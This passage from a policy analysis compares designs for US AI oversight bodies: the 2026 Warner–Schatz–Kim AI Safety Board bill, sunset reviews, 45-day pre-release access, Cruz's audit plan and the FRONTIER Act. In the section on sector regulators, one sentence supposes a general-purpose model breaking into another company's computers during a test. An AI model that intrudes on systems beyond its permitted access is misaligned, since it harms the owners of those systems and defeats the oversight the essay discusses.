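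Such suits can produce results. GAO found in 2014 that nine of the 32 major rules the Environmental Protection Agency issued over five years followed settlements of lawsuits about missed deadlines. But the suits also let whoever sues partly set the agency's priorities, and court orders don't guarantee a working body. India's construction workers' boards, for example, left most of their money unspent for years after the Supreme Court ordered states to set them up.

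Whether a lawsuit could force appointments to an American AI board would depend largely on who appoints the members. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a suit over missing presidential nominations would probably fail. A suit against a cabinet secretary who ignored a clear deadline would have a better chance, if the plaintiff could show injury from the delay.

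#### An end date with review

Under a sunset clause, a body closes on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Before that date, legislators have to review whether the body does anything. Texas has used this system since 1977, usually on a twelve-year cycle, and has abolished about 40 agencies outright.

An end date also gives opponents power, because they only have to block the renewal. In 2017 the Texas legislature adjourned without renewing the state's medical board, which licenses doctors, and the governor had to call a special session to save it. An AI board would be especially vulnerable, since its opponents have plenty of money for lobbying. A compulsory public review without automatic closure keeps most of the benefit without this danger. Twelve years between reviews would also be far too long for AI, and every two or three years makes more sense.

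### The Senate bill for an AI Safety Board

On 29 September 2026, the day the White House Accord appeared, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. He sponsors it with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* calls the bill the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Warner needed unanimous consent, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, blocked the request by objecting.

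Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the main duties. The board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of the most advanced models would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security faced an imminent threat. Schatz told Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, that he wants a public body because AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

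Public debate has covered these duties and Cruz's objections much more than how the board would be formed, so all seven protective provisions are best marked as unclear rather than absent. Other 2026 proposals contain some of these provisions or similar ones.

| Provision | Warner–Schatz–Kim bill | Nearest equivalent in another 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Default authority | Unclear | Warner's July bill sends models to an existing agency |
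| Holdover terms | Unclear | None known |
| Funding floor | Unclear | House draft authorises $100 million a year, which is not a floor |
| Duties that wait for the body | Unclear | Sanders–Casar bill pauses development until the department is staffed |
| Published minutes and vacancies | Unclear | FRONTIER Act has a public registry of developers and yearly GAO reports |
| Right to sue over inaction | Unclear | Senate negotiators discussed court challenges by developers, but these concern government action |
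| End date with review | Unclear | House draft's authorisation runs only to fiscal 2029 |

The July bill shows why it matters who receives the models. The bill (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) would also have created a board, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. But developers would have given their models to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. That agency already has staff and secure computers, so the duty to share models could have started without the board. However, the bill did not require government approval before a release or make developers fix what the testers found.

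In the September bill the board itself receives the models, so if it has no members yet or loses its quorum, the effect depends on when the 45 days start. If they start when a developer offers access, the developer can wait 45 days and release a model that nobody has examined. If they start only when the board accepts the model, a board without a quorum stops every release, and the whole industry will want the seats filled. This second rule is a milder form of the Sanders–Casar pause and carries a similar risk, because a government could block new models by appointing nobody. A better solution is to let a named official at Commerce accept models until the board has a quorum.

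The 45-day period also affects how many models the board must review at once. If six developers each released a model every six weeks, the board would have six or seven under review at any time (6 × 45 ÷ 42 ≈ 6.4). With a 21-day period it would have three. The longer period gives evaluators more time for each model but doesn't reduce the number that arrive, so a board with too few staff would fall behind under either rule.

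*Slaughter* almost certainly rules out protecting this board's members from dismissal. Congress could still, at almost no cost, give them staggered terms, let them stay for a limited time after their terms expire, and require a published list of vacancies. Dependable funding is harder to secure because it requires either fees on developers or a yearly fight over the budget.

The bill's chances depend heavily on the next Congress, and even a majority may not be enough. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). If the Senate keeps its usual 60-vote threshold, Moe's theory predicts that supporters will have to accept some features they dislike. Changes to the appointment, funding or review clauses will deserve as much attention as the main powers in the bill.

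### The case against a new board

Cruz told the Senate that Warner's bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges". He has been negotiating a different plan with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under that plan, as Reuters describes it, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also debating a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a release.

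This plan avoids the problems of forming a board, because the country nearly always has a commerce secretary and the courts already exist. Under Moe's theory, the added court review would be a typical way for opponents to slow an agency down. Cruz could reply that a judge ought to review any decision to ban a product. Both may be right, and the delay matters more in AI than elsewhere because blocking a model after a year in court achieves very little.

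The FRONTIER Act also has no board. It lets one new official, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, make the rules, and the secretary would appoint that official, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The official would also receive incident reports and license the outside organisations that assess developers. Work could start after one appointment and would not depend on a quorum, but one resignation would leave the post empty, as has happened at the US AI centre.

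Trump goes further and argues that existing law is enough. According to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*, he said AI companies would regulate themselves and "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI". Both agencies are formed, funded and staffed, but they mostly act after someone has broken the law, and prosecutors have no general power to test a model before release. The administration has a voluntary scheme for early testing. In the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), five Democratic senators called the administration's oversight of new models unpredictable and its standards opaque.

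Supporters of sector regulators make a stronger case. Britain's 2023 white paper on AI relied on the regulators that already oversee medicines, finance and other fields, because they know how people use AI in those fields. EU governments found it much easier to list existing bodies than to give authorities new powers, which supports this argument.

An existing regulator can still do the job badly, as New York City's consumer department did with the law on AI in hiring. Sector regulators also have no obvious responsibility for a general-purpose model that breaks into another company's computers during a test. A medicines agency would not look for this, and a bank supervisor would notice only if the model broke into a bank's computers.

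Central supervision covers that gap with one expert team instead of many, but a hostile leader or a hiring freeze then affects all oversight at once. That risk is probably worth accepting for the most advanced models, because there are too few qualified evaluators to staff dozens of agencies. Existing regulators are better suited to oversee AI in medical devices or bank software.

A law could also use both an existing agency and a new board, at different times. It could give the agency the right of access to models from the first day, transfer that right to the board once the board has a quorum and a budget, and return it to the agency automatically if the board loses either.
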